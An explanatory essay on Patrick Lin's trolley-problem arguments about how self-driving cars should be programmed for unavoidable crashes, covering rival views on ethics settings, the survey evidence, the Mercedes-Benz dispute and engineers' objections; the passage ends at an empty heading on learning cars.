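# Patrick Lin's trolley-problem argument about self-driving cars, and the replies to it

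## Lin's argument that crash decisions are moral choices made in advance

Software steers and brakes a self-driving car, so what the car does in an emergency depends on how people programmed or trained that software long before. Between 2013 and 2015, while Google and several carmakers were developing early models, the philosopher Patrick Lin argued that this preparation involves moral choices, particularly about whom the car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. He argued largely through thought experiments, imagined cases simplified to isolate one moral factor. The best known was the trolley problem. Engineers, roboticists and other philosophers replied that such cases misrepresent how the cars work and distract from more important questions.

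Lin teaches philosophy at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo. He directs the university's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, a think tank that has studied the risks and ethics of new technologies, including robotics and artificial intelligence, since 2007.

### The trolley problem

The original trolley case appears in Philippa Foot's paper on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track he chooses. Foot took it as obvious that he should steer towards the one. She was puzzled that most people would nonetheless be appalled if a judge framed and executed an innocent man to stop rioters from killing five hostages, though the numbers are the same. She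 explained the difference by arguing that the negative duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the positive duty to help them. The tram driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would be injuring one man to help five others.

In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) gave the decision to a bystander. The driver has fainted, and a bystander at a switch can send the trolley onto a side track where one workman stands. If the bystander does nothing, he kills nobody, so he has to choose between killing one person (causing a death by acting) and letting five die (failing to prevent deaths already under way). Thomson held that he may throw the switch, although many people think killing is worse than letting die. She concluded that the words "kill" and "let die" are too blunt to solve the problem. In her footbridge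 variant, the only way to stop the trolley is to shove a fat man off a bridge into its path, and everybody she asked said this would be wrong. She explained the difference in terms of rights. Shoving a man infringes his rights even if he comes to no harm, while turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's.

In his introduction to the collection *The Trolley Problem*, Hallvard Lillehammer explains that philosophers usually reserve the name "trolley problem" for the puzzle of why such pairs of cases get different verdicts. In the debate about cars, the name mostly refers to the single choice between five deaths and one. Lillehammer adds that Thomson later changed her mind and concluded that the bystander may not divert the trolley.

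### The 2013 article

Lin introduced the problem to general readers in *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an article published in The Atlantic in October 2013. He opens with a tree branch sticking out onto a highway. A human driver would drift over the centre line to go round it. A car programmed to obey the traffic laws might stop instead, because the law forbids crossing a double yellow line, and the driver behind would run into it. So obeying the law does not guarantee a safe or sensible result, and in an emergency a good driver may have reason to break the speed limit. There was also little law on self-driving cars themselves. Lin cites the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who thought they were probably legal in the United States only because the law permits whatever it does not prohibit. Where the law gives no guidance, Lin concludes, designers must return to moral first principles.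 He hoped legislatures would fill the gap, but they too would need moral reasons for the rules they wrote.

Lin then uses the bystander version of the trolley problem and the footbridge variant to show that counting lives does not settle every case. He explains the footbridge case by the difference between intending a death and merely foreseeing it. The person at the switch hopes the lone workman will get away, whereas the person on the bridge needs the large man to be struck. Foot had examined this explanation in 1967 and preferred her own, so Lin's is one of several. His argument about cars depends only on the weaker claim that something besides the number of lives matters.

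Lin's central point is that programmers, unlike drivers in an emergency, "do have the time to get it right" and so bear more responsibility for a bad outcome. A driver who swerves into oncoming traffic when she could have swerved into a field has done something terrible, but others may forgive her because she acted on instinct in a fraction of a second. If a car makes the same swerve because of a rule somebody wrote in advance, that person can be blamed for it.

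Lin expected readers to object that a car would almost never encounter a trolley case. He answers that programmers must tell the car how to act in every foreseeable situation and set principles for unforeseen ones. Most human drivers will never face the choice, but a programmer cannot avoid it so easily, because a car with no special rule for a situation will still do something when it arises. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks rare cases need no thought, but it does not establish that they need their own rules, since a general instruction to brake might cover them well enough.

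Lin also points to more common choices. When an animal runs into the road, someone or something has to decide whether to brake, how hard, and whether to swerve, and the answer depends on the animal's size and what is behind the car. The rest of the article covers other worries, including whether insurers could judge the risk, whether hackers could take over the cars, and whether other drivers would exploit the cars' caution by cutting in front of them.

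### From avoiding crashes to choosing targets

Lin (2016) develops the argument in more detail in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, a book chapter addressed largely to the car industry. After opening with a dilemma about a girl and a grandmother, he considers the suggestion that a car in trouble should simply brake or give control back to the human. He replies that braking hard can be the wrong move on a wet road or with a truck close behind. Giving back control takes too long, because drivers in some simulator experiments needed up to 40 seconds to understand the situation again, and in a typical accident they have only one or two. Some crashes will also happen whatever the car does, for instance when a pedestrian steps out too close to it.

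Transportation research supported Lin on this last point. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Noah Goodall argued that even perfectly functioning automated vehicles will crash, and said he knew of no published work on how a highly automated car should crash when it must. Lin calls this missing skill crash-optimization, which means choosing the course of action likely to do the least harm when a crash is unavoidable.

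Software can do this with a cost function, a formula that scores each possible manoeuvre by its expected harm or other drawbacks, so that the program can pick the lowest score. Suppose the car must hit one of two vehicles in the neighbouring lanes. Designers who want above all to protect the car's own occupants will give a lower score to hitting the lighter vehicle, such as a Mini Cooper or a motorcycle. Designers who put other people first will give a lower score to hitting something heavy with a good safety record, such as a Volvo SUV. Under either policy, the software will always hit one kind of road user rather than another, which Lin calls targeting. Under the second policy, Volvo owners carry an extra risk through no fault of their own, when they may have bought the car because they cared about safety or needed room for a large family.

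In an earlier article, which Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian* quotes, Lin likened such software to the targeting algorithms of military weapons. The comparison is loose, because someone who fires a weapon wants to hit the target, while a carmaker whose software steers towards a Volvo would rather the Volvo got out of the way. Lin's own distinction between intending a death and foreseeing it separates the two cases. His complaint about fairness does not depend on the military comparison. It is that a rule in a million cars repeatedly puts the burden on the same group, whereas a single driver's swerve harms whoever happens to be there.

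Lin's clearest example, which he credits to Goodall's work as well as to his own journalism, is a car that is about to crash and can swerve into either of two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without. The choice makes hardly any difference to the car's occupants. The rider without a helmet would probably die, so a program that minimizes harm steers into the rider with one, who is hit because she took a precaution. Lin adds that riders might leave their helmets at home to avoid becoming the preferred target, and that buyers might avoid safe brands of car for the same reason. This effect on behaviour is doubtful, because a helmet helps in every kind of crash, while self-driving cars are rare and would rarely face this choice. But the program would still be unfair to the helmeted rider even if nobody changed their habits.

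Someone might reply that the car should hit the rider without a helmet, who was reckless and so has less claim to protection. Lin does not rule this out, but he observes that anyone who argues this way is weighing what each rider deserves, which is a matter of justice, rather than minimizing harm. More generally, he argues that better sensors may detect what is in front of a car, and engineers may use physics to predict how badly each person would be hurt, but neither can determine how much weight the car's cost function should give an injury to a passenger relative to an injury to a cyclist. He writes that values of this kind are "something that we humans must stipulate".

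### The seized wheel and the waiting car

In Lin's car version of the trolley problem, you are driving an autonomous car in manual mode and, through malice or inattention, are about to run over five pedestrians. The crash-avoidance system takes control and swerves in the only direction it can, killing one pedestrian. Lin had earlier used a version of this story, in which the driver aims at the five, to open *Here's a Terrible Idea*, his article against letting owners adjust their car's ethics settings.

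The human driver matters to the example because a car that was already driving itself would be in the position of Foot's tram driver. It would kill five people by carrying on, so the distinction between killing and letting die would give it no reason to stay on course. With a person at the wheel, the system is closer to Thomson's bystander. If it does nothing, the car and its manufacturer merely let five people die, and perhaps bear no responsibility for what the driver did. If it intervenes, they have killed someone. Lin finds both designs defensible and asks only that the manufacturer be able to defend the one it picks. Thomson's 1985 view permits the system to swerve. A manufacturer may not be much of a bystander, though, since Thomson's "just happens to be there", while the manufacturer built and sold both the car and the system that could have saved the five. Even so, the distinction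 between killing and letting die seems to matter more for systems that correct a human driver than for cars with no driver.

Another case in the chapter is a more extreme example of the point about forethought. A self-driving car is waiting at an intersection while children cross in front of it. A pickup truck comes up from behind and is about to hit it, which would give the passenger whiplash at worst. Following a sensible rule to avoid collisions whenever it safely can, the car turns right, out of the way. The truck goes on through the crossing and kills a couple of the children. Lin holds that the car, or the passenger, killed them by removing the obstruction that shielded them. (Foot described removing an obstacle as one kind of allowing, so calling this killing is open to dispute.) A human who did the same in a panic might be forgiven. But on Lin's account, the deaths could be construed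 as premeditated homicide if the programmer wrote the rule knowing that it could have this result, and as gross negligence if she did not know.

This leaves out the most likely kind of programmer, who knew that the rule would occasionally go wrong and kept it because it prevented far more injuries than it caused. Officials who set a speed limit above walking pace similarly foresee deaths without intending any, and nobody calls them murderers. The more modest form of the argument, which accuses no one of homicide, is that people who have time to think about a danger have a duty to do so and should be ready to explain what they decided. Lin relies on this form when he advises manufacturers to debate and publish their reasoning before the crashes happen.

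Lin has also applied the argument to software that learns. According to the abstract of a talk he gave at Santa Clara University, decisions by learning algorithms seem premeditated "in an important sense", just as scripted ones do. This claim is harder to defend, because engineers who train a car on many examples of driving may never have considered the crash in question. They still owe the public careful testing, as the makers of any dangerous machine do, but nobody decided in advance about that particular death.

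### The school bus

Lin uses a school-bus case to test consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Your car is driving you along a narrow cliff road when a bus carrying 28 children comes round a corner, partly in your lane. The car can either brake and hit the bus, which endangers 30 people (the children, the bus driver and you), or drive off the cliff, which will certainly kill you but nobody else.

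If *N* people are in the collision and each has on average a probability *p* of dying, the expected number of deaths is *N* × *p*. A rule that minimizes expected deaths sends the car over the cliff when *N* × *p* is greater than one, or when *p* is greater than 1/*N*. For the bus, that threshold is one in 30. Lin supposes that the real odds are one in three, so the collision would kill 10 people on average, while going over the cliff would kill one.

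He then replaces the bus with a car carrying five people. Six are now at risk, counting you, and the threshold rises to one in six. At odds of one in 10, a collision would cause 0.6 expected deaths, so your car should stay on the road. Lin presents these as "the same average odds of death", but the bus passengers faced odds of one in three. At those odds, hitting the smaller car would cause two expected deaths, and your car should again drive over the cliff. If he had used one in 10 for both vehicles, the expected deaths would have been three for the bus and 0.6 for the car, giving the contrast he wanted.

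The slip does not damage his general point, but it shows how much depends on a probability that no car on a cliff road could estimate with confidence. The rule is also harsher than his figures suggest. At odds of one in 25, a collision with the bus would cause 1.2 expected deaths, slightly more than the one death at the cliff, so the car would drive off the cliff and kill a passenger who had a 96 per cent chance of surviving the collision.

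Lin is troubled less by the arithmetic than by the lack of consent. People might admire a driver who chose to go over the cliff, but a self-driving car could make that choice for a passenger who never knew it was possible. Lin calls such a sacrifice "perhaps noble if voluntary, but criminal if not". Stanford CIS's *Should a Driverless Car Decide Who Lives or Dies?* quotes him as saying that he would not want his car to trade his life for one or two others, nor to put him first however many people would die.

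### The TED-Ed video

In December 2015 Lin condensed the argument into a short animated film, *The ethical dilemma of self-driving cars*, for TED-Ed, TED's educational arm. In the film, other vehicles hem in a self-driving car on a highway when a heavy object falls off the truck ahead. The car cannot stop in time. It can hit the object and perhaps sacrifice its passenger, swerve right into a motorcycle to protect the passenger, or swerve left into an SUV, whose occupants would have a good chance of surviving. Lin says that if a human were driving, we would regard any of these as a panicked reaction, without forethought or malice. He argues that when a programmer instructs a car to make the same move under conditions it may meet later, it looks more like premeditated homicide. He also grants that self-driving cars should greatly reduce road deaths.

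Lin returns to the two motorcyclists, then ends with questions for his viewers. Would they buy a car that always saved as many lives as possible, or one that saved its owner no matter what? Should a car consider who its passengers are and the details of their lives? He wonders whether a random choice might be better than one made in advance to minimize harm. He also asks who should make these decisions, and names programmers, companies and governments without choosing among them.

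## Who should choose the car's priorities: the user, the maker or the state

The philosopher Jason Millar thinks that the person in the car should make some of these choices. In his tunnel problem, a self-driving car is carrying its user along a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out and trips in front of a narrow tunnel. The car cannot stop in time, so it must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill the user. Writing for The Conversation, Millar describes this as an end-of-life decision, which under medical ethics generally belongs to the person whose life is at stake. Doctors may recommend chemotherapy, for example, but the patient decides whether to have it. Millar thinks the tunnel problem has no correct answer that designers could apply to everyone, so designers who pick one are imposing an arbitrary choice on people with different convictions, which he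 calls paternalism by design.

Lin argued against adjustable ethics settings in *Wired* in August 2014, and Millar replied there the next month with *You Should Have a Say in Your Robot Car’s Code of Ethics*. Millar (2014) recalled that physicians once made important treatment decisions for their patients and often deceived them about it. He suggested that where deep moral commitments are at stake, a maker's failure to get the user's informed consent could count as a kind of product defect. A carmaker that ignored users' explicit moral preferences would then be liable, like a doctor who treats a patient without asking. Millar admitted that this would make cars considerably harder to design.

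A later paper, *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, cites a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative about the tunnel problem. Seventy-seven per cent of participants said that engineers had no moral authority to decide what the car should do, but they split almost evenly over whether users or policymakers should decide.

The medical comparison has an obvious weakness because chemotherapy affects only the patient, while the choice in the tunnel problem also affects a child. A commenter on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog post *The Tunnel Problem* proposed a closer comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Consent explains why a car should not kill its user without asking, but it does not give the user any authority over the child.

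In the post itself, the philosopher Roger Crisp raises a different difficulty for Millar, who would not let users choose a program that swerves only to avoid males. Crisp asks why, if there is no right answer, people's convictions should count only within a certain range. He finds it simpler to suppose that there is a right answer and nobody knows it. He then argues that hardly anyone would blame a driver for giving her life to save the child, while some would call hitting the child unjust killing, so a driver who wants to avoid doing wrong should swerve. Crisp extends this to the programming of cars, but another commenter pointed out that few people would approve of a forced sacrifice. Lin had also distinguished chosen from forced sacrifice in discussing the car on the cliff road. Crisp's argument gives designers much less reason to choose self-sacrifice for users than it gives users to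 choose it themselves.

### A dial between self and others

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) worked out what an ethics setting might do. The simplest version of their knob has three positions. In altruistic mode the car sacrifices its passengers to save anyone else, in impartial mode it counts all lives equally and minimizes deaths, and in egoistic mode it puts its passengers first. Altruistic mode does not necessarily save the most lives, since it would sacrifice a full car of passengers for one pedestrian. When the passengers are safe either way, as when the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, the car minimizes deaths in every mode.

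Real crashes involve probabilities, so the three also describe a continuous dial. Its position, *x*, is the weight of the passenger's life, and 1 − *x* is the weight of another person's. The car multiplies each weight by the probability that the person will die and picks the manoeuvre with the lower result:

- swerving scores *x* × (the passenger's probability of dying)
- staying on course scores (1 − *x*) × (the other person's probability of dying)

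Suppose that swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger and staying on course has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. With the dial at 0.6, the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as the pedestrian's. Swerving scores 0.30 (0.5 × 0.6) and staying on course scores 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4), so the car chooses the lower score and swerves. If the user turns the dial past about 0.64, the car stays on course. The choice also depends on the odds. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 per cent, staying on course would score 0.28 and the car would stay on course even at 0.6, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

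An extremely selfish user might count their own life 99 times as much as anyone else's. The car would then choose certain death for a pedestrian over a 2 per cent risk of death for its passenger. Contissa and his co-authors doubt that the law should excuse this, and leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings.

### Whether a setting moves the blame

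The Conversation's *Self-driving cars need ‘adjustable ethics’ set by owners* proposed that carmakers could shift liability to owners by letting them choose what the car does in an accident. Lin argued in Wired that this would not work, because a maker that offers a setting is still to blame for what the setting allows. He also argued that handing the decision to the user does not make it easier to get right. His point about forethought applies to the user too, who has plenty of time to think while choosing a setting at home.

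Contissa and colleagues reply that the law may treat users more leniently than programmers. A human driver who hits pedestrians to save her own life might plead necessity, a defence for people who do harm to escape a serious danger. Programmers are not in danger, so they may not have this defence, and a rule that kills several pedestrians to save one passenger would be very hard to justify. If the passenger chooses the setting, the defence may apply, because the passenger's own life is at risk.

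This argument is clever, but it has a gap. They say that necessity requires a present danger, and someone adjusting a dial before setting off is not in one. They also say that users cannot excuse themselves by claiming they merely let people die, because users made the choice in advance. It is not clear why choosing in advance should rule out that excuse but not necessity.

They do agree with Lin that a maker would be liable for a dial that allowed illegal settings. The obvious remedy is to limit the available settings, but whoever sets the limits makes part of the choice that the dial was supposed to leave to the user.

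*Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (2020) presents the user's responsibility as an advantage because it reduces the chance that a machine will do harm for which nobody seems responsible. Lin could agree and still say that the maker is responsible too.

Lin prefers his earlier remedy, that makers publish and defend their reasoning. In Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, he adds that it would be reasonable to put a cyclist's safety above a driver's, perhaps on the principle that whoever introduces a new risk should bear most of it. In his chapter in the collection *Autonomes Fahren*, he warns that no answer will satisfy everyone, so the industry needs to tell users and the public what to expect. He also doesn't trust makers to decide alone. Stanford CIS's *Give your car a conscience* quotes him as saying that we "can't leave it up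 to manufacturers to do what they want". Publishing the rules would let people criticize a bad choice, but someone would still need the power to overrule it.

### The argument for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in a 2017 paper that the state should choose the car's priorities. Their objection to personal settings concerns the outcome for everyone, not blame. Bracanović explains in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that they think free choice would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had acted selfishly.

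Suppose Ana and Ben each own a self-driving car. If both cars minimize deaths, each owner has a 4 in a million chance of dying in a crash this year. Switching to a protective setting lowers the owner's risk by 1 in a million and raises the other owner's by 2 in a million. These figures are invented, and the table gives the resulting risks per million.

| | Ben's car minimizes deaths | Ben's car protects Ben |
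|---|---|---|
| **Ana's car minimizes deaths** | Ana 4, Ben 4 | Ana 6, Ben 3 |
| **Ana's car protects Ana** | Ana 3, Ben 6 | Ana 5, Ben 5 |

If Ben's car minimizes deaths, Ana can cut her risk from 4 to 3 by choosing protection. If Ben's car protects him, she can cut hers from 6 to 5. Ben can reason the same way, so they both choose protection and each face a risk of 5, when they would have faced 4 if both cars minimized deaths. Gogoll and Müller expect that even people willing to sacrifice themselves would eventually switch to protection, once they saw selfish drivers taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller want the state to make every car minimize harm to everyone affected, preferably through an industry standard that binds manufacturers.

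The dilemma arises only if a protective setting harms other people more than it protects its owner. It also assumes that Ana and Ben face equal risk, but real road users don't. Someone who always walks gains nothing from protective settings, so they have a simple reason to want a mandate. A car that minimizes deaths is a greater risk to someone who usually travels alone than to someone with a full car.

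*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* also concludes that free choice would create a collective problem and that governments need to legislate. It adds that if people could program their cars to recognize demographic features, they would probably set the cars to save people like themselves or their own families.

A commenter on Crisp's post gave a more ordinary example. Suppose makers found that driving at 80 per cent of the speed limit would prevent almost all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists but make journeys take 25 per cent longer. The commenter expected most owners to override the restriction if they could. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) found that safety was the main justification for an automated vehicle's everyday decisions, and that efficiency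 and comfort were secondary. That ranking counts against an override, though people may agree with it in principle and still prefer a faster journey.

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that a selfish personal setting uses other people merely as a means to save the passenger. Under a mandatory setting, the state uses people in the same way and also takes a moral decision away from the individual, which a German government commission also called paternalistic. He compares the mandatory setting to killing a healthy hospital patient so that five others can have his organs. This would save more lives than it took, but most utilitarians would still object, partly because people would become afraid of hospitals.

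His alternative is a car with no rules for choosing one life over another. Lin pointed out in 2013 that such a car would still do something in a crash. If it brakes and stays in its lane, the people in that lane bear the risk, even though nobody has compared their lives with anyone else's. If the state wanted every car to behave this way, it would have to forbid other settings.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

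Gogoll and Müller assume that many people would protect themselves if they could choose. The best-known evidence for this comes from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which the journal *Science* published in 2016. They ran six online surveys of 1,928 US residents in total between June and November 2015. They recruited the participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

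In the first survey, of 182 people, 76 per cent said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey it averaged only 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save just one.

The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car with someone else, such as a family member. Participants leaned towards calling it moral to sacrifice the passengers to save pedestrians, even with a family member on board. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would do this was 19 on a 100-point scale, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) later put the dilemma to language models. In one version, the car must either hit 20 pedestrians on a bridge or go through a barrier into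 the river.

Respondents did not want the government to decide either. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing such sacrifices was below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government made cars minimize casualties.

These results make it plausible that a free choice of settings would put many protective cars on the road, but they do not show how many. The purchases were hypothetical, the scenarios treated the deaths as certain, and the questions drew attention to the one kind of crash in which a car would kill its own buyer. Bonnefon and colleagues did not ask people how they would set an adjustable car, and they warned that opinions on such a new issue might change.

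In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan, and found that people in both countries were less willing to buy a car with a mandatory ethical setting than one that let them choose. Their choices were not all selfish, though. Most of the British respondents wanted a car that would save the most lives or protect their family, while the Japanese respondents preferred one that would save pedestrians. If people really chose this way, the prisoner's dilemma would be much weaker in Japan.

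Both studies raise the possibility that a mandatory setting could increase deaths by putting people off self-driving cars. Suppose that, for the same amount of driving, ordinary cars cause 100 deaths, self-driving cars with personal settings cause 10, and self-driving cars with a mandatory setting cause 9. The mandate would increase total deaths if it led more than one in 91 buyers to choose an ordinary car instead. These figures are again invented, but the less often a setting affects who dies, the fewer lost buyers it takes to cancel the benefit of a mandate.

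Developers could also train a car on people's judgements instead of writing a rule. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) had two people with no training in ethical theory compare pairs of responses to imagined crashes and say which was more ethical. They used the answers to train software that was supposed to minimize casualties, but it chose the action that did so in only 42.5 per cent of test cases. In about half of the scenarios, it favoured self-sacrifice over minimizing casualties, which the researchers traced to the raters' preferences. This does not contradict the earlier surveys, because the raters were judging imaginary cars rather than buying one. Two people cannot represent the public, but the experiment shows that with this kind of training, whoever supplies the ratings chooses the car's priorities.

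### The Mercedes-Benz dispute

In October 2016 Mercedes-Benz appeared to have made the choice already. According to Motor Authority, Car and Driver reported on 7 October that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. The magazine quoted Christoph von Hugo, the company's manager of driver assistance systems, who said that if only one death could be prevented with certainty, the car should "save the one in the car".

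He reasoned that if a car sacrifices its occupants, nobody knows what will happen next to the people it was trying to save (Morris, 2016, *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*). With one life on each side, that uncertainty could justify protecting the passenger even on an impartial setting, but it would not justify protecting one passenger over 20 pedestrians who would probably survive if the car swerved.

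Mercedes-Benz then said that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed a statement in which its parent company, Daimler, denied having decided in favour of occupants. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives, and that German law did not allow choosing one person over another. It promised to follow the law and whatever society found acceptable. When Jalopnik contacted Car and Driver, the magazine had not yet heard of any error.

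Jalopnik also remarked that either choice would hurt Mercedes, because buyers would avoid a car that might sacrifice them and everyone else would resent one that would not. Lin's advice to publish and defend the rules is therefore commercially risky, and carmakers have a reason to want the state to decide. Von Hugo expected the question to matter less than people thought. He told Car and Driver that 99 per cent of the engineering work went into preventing such situations.

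## The objection that real cars do not face trolley problems

Many engineers thought philosophers had chosen a problem cars do not have, and von Hugo expressed this view mildly. Some critics say trolley cases almost never happen, or that braking deals with them. Others say the cases misdescribe how a car makes decisions or learns to make them.

### How often anyone chooses whom to hit

In a 2017 blog post, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, asked readers how many times they had been forced to choose which group of people to drive into. He argued that if neither they nor anyone they knew had ever faced that choice, self-driving cars would not face it either. He thought the priority was to make the cars as safe as possible, which would depend on getting them to perceive the many rare and odd situations that occur on real roads. He also doubted that a car could tell different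 kinds of people apart, such as nuns and robbers.

*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, also argues that trolley cases are too contrived to guide engineering or policy. Axios' *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019) adds that publicity about these cases may be making people distrust self-driving cars.

Brooks's question is a poor test, though, because it cannot distinguish something that never happens from something very rare. Suppose a forced choice comes up once in a billion miles (an invented figure). A hundred people who each drive 13,000 miles a year for 50 years would cover 65 million miles in total, and there is only about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would ever face the choice. But Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so it would come up about 3,000 times a year across the country.

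Lin replies that designers must still specify what the car does, and this holds however rarely such dilemmas occur. His example of an animal in the road is also common, since experts estimated that deer cause more than a million crashes a year in the United States. Swerving to avoid a deer may put the car in a ditch on the right or in oncoming traffic on the left, so somebody has to decide how much weight the software should give each outcome. Because cars do encounter deer, this example supports Lin better than his dilemma about the girl and the grandmother does.

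### Whether braking is the answer

Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, said in August 2016 that its cars had never had to choose between a baby stroller and a grandmother, and that facing such a choice would usually mean the car had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) quotes him as saying that the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'". He reasoned that the car detects what is directly in front of it with the most certainty, and that it controls its movement more precisely when braking than when swerving.

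Lin's wet roads and tailgating trucks are exceptions to this rule, but Chatham had allowed for exceptions. Lin also considers the reply that braking works in most emergencies and that its benefits far outweigh the harm in the few cases it makes worse. He answers only with a warning against "morality by math". That isn't enough, because if braking is the best general policy, an objector needs to explain whom it treats unfairly.

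Lin is more persuasive about collisions that are physically unavoidable. A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 30 mph, braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 13 metres to stop. If a child steps out 8 metres ahead, the car will hit the child at about 18 mph even if it reacts instantly. At 20 mph, it would stop in less than 6 metres.

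Chatham might say that the mistake was driving at 30. But if the child was behind a parked van on an ordinary street, avoiding that mistake means slowing down for every parked van. Noah Goodall, quoted in Ethics Alarms' *Self driving car ethics* (2017), said that a car could guarantee pedestrians' safety only by slowing to a crawl whenever one was walking nearby. Engineers who want to prevent dilemmas still have to decide how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety.

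Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reports a stronger argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that cars will not choose between victims. Himmelreich argues that a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in a dilemma, and a car going too fast to avoid one probably lacks the control to choose. This must make such choices rarer, but there may still be speeds at which a car can steer but cannot stop in time.

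Google's own people had said what their cars would do if a collision was unavoidable. In 2014 Sebastian Thrun, the founder of Google X, said such a car "would go for the smaller thing". Lin replied by email that the smaller object "could be a baby stroller or a small child". Both remarks appear in the blog Ethics Alarms, which draws on an earlier Business Insider report. Thrun's rule protects the passengers but ignores what the obstacles are. By March 2016 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, was instead telling the Los Angeles Times that the cars would try hardest to avoid cyclists and pedestrians, then other moving things.

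Google had also published example risk magnitudes, which the cycling site road.cc reported as 20,000 for a head-on crash with another car and 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian. Google used the figures only to show how its algorithm worked, but they make the value judgement easy to see. If the software multiplies each figure by the probability of the crash, a 4 per cent chance of a head-on crash scores 800 and a 1 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian scores 1,000, so the car would accept the first risk to avoid the second. Crash data can help to estimate the probabilities, but it cannot show that hitting a pedestrian should count five times as much as a head-on crash.

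### Many small decisions under uncertainty

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that a self-driving car's decisions differ in form from the one in the trolley problem. The bystander at the switch makes one choice and knows the outcome of each option. Roff thinks the car's decisions are better described by a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of choices with incomplete information.

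A self-driving car may approach a parked van when its sensors cannot detect whether someone behind the van is about to step out. The car therefore works with a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world. It might start with a 10 per cent probability that someone is coming. It takes an action, such as slowing slightly, and its sensors then detect movement beside the van. If they would detect this 80 per cent of the time when someone is coming and 20 per cent of the time otherwise, the probability rises to about 31 per cent (0.08 divided by 0.26). The car can now brake harder, check its sensors again and update its belief.

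A reward scores each result, for example with a large penalty for hitting someone and a small one for being late. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Calculating it exactly can be impractical, so engineers use approximations.

Roff adds that a car of this kind would have to practise trolley cases hundreds or thousands of times, and somebody would first have to specify which outcome was right. Philosophers have not agreed on that, and they cannot work it out from the mathematics. Cars may not all use the model she describes, but her point about timing requires only that they act repeatedly on uncertain information, which they all have to do.

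Lin had defended the cases in a 2017 Forbes article that Roff quotes. He wrote that a trolley case "isolates and stress-tests" assumptions about unavoidable crashes, in particular about whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. In his 2016 chapter, he compares using such cases to sending spiders into space to see how weak gravity affects their webs, an experiment to which nobody objects on the grounds that spiders do not naturally live there.

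Roff does not discuss the spiders, but she accepts that philosophers design such cases to test intuitions rather than to describe the world. She replies that a case designed for one purpose may not suit another. A trolley case assumes a person who understands the situation and can weigh conflicting duties, and a car can do neither. This is a good reason not to treat the car as a moral agent, but it is a weaker objection to Lin's argument, because he was asking what the programmers should do.

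Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, yet the law is useful for real ones. He argues that a case that will never happen can likewise show which features of an action matter morally. In his example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. A self-driving car can either brake, in which case he will kill them, or accelerate into him, killing him and saving them. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to hit him. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so something besides the amount of harm must matter.

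He aims this at De Freitas and his co-authors, who wrote that avoiding harm is the main safety goal for any driver. They could reply that a main goal need not be the only thing that matters. Still, the example tests a general principle without predicting a crash, as Lin intended his spider example to do.

Keeling also responds to the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, who had argued that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. He points out that a car weighing risks needs values for the possible outcomes as well as probabilities. Trolley cases help with the values, he says, and were never meant to supply the probabilities. On this view, Roff's complaint that the mathematics needs a right answer first is a reason to think about trolley cases.

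This seems correct, but some moral questions are about the probabilities themselves. For example, the question of whether it is fair to double one person's risk to halve another's cannot come up in a story where everyone's fate is already known.

### Cars that learn from examples

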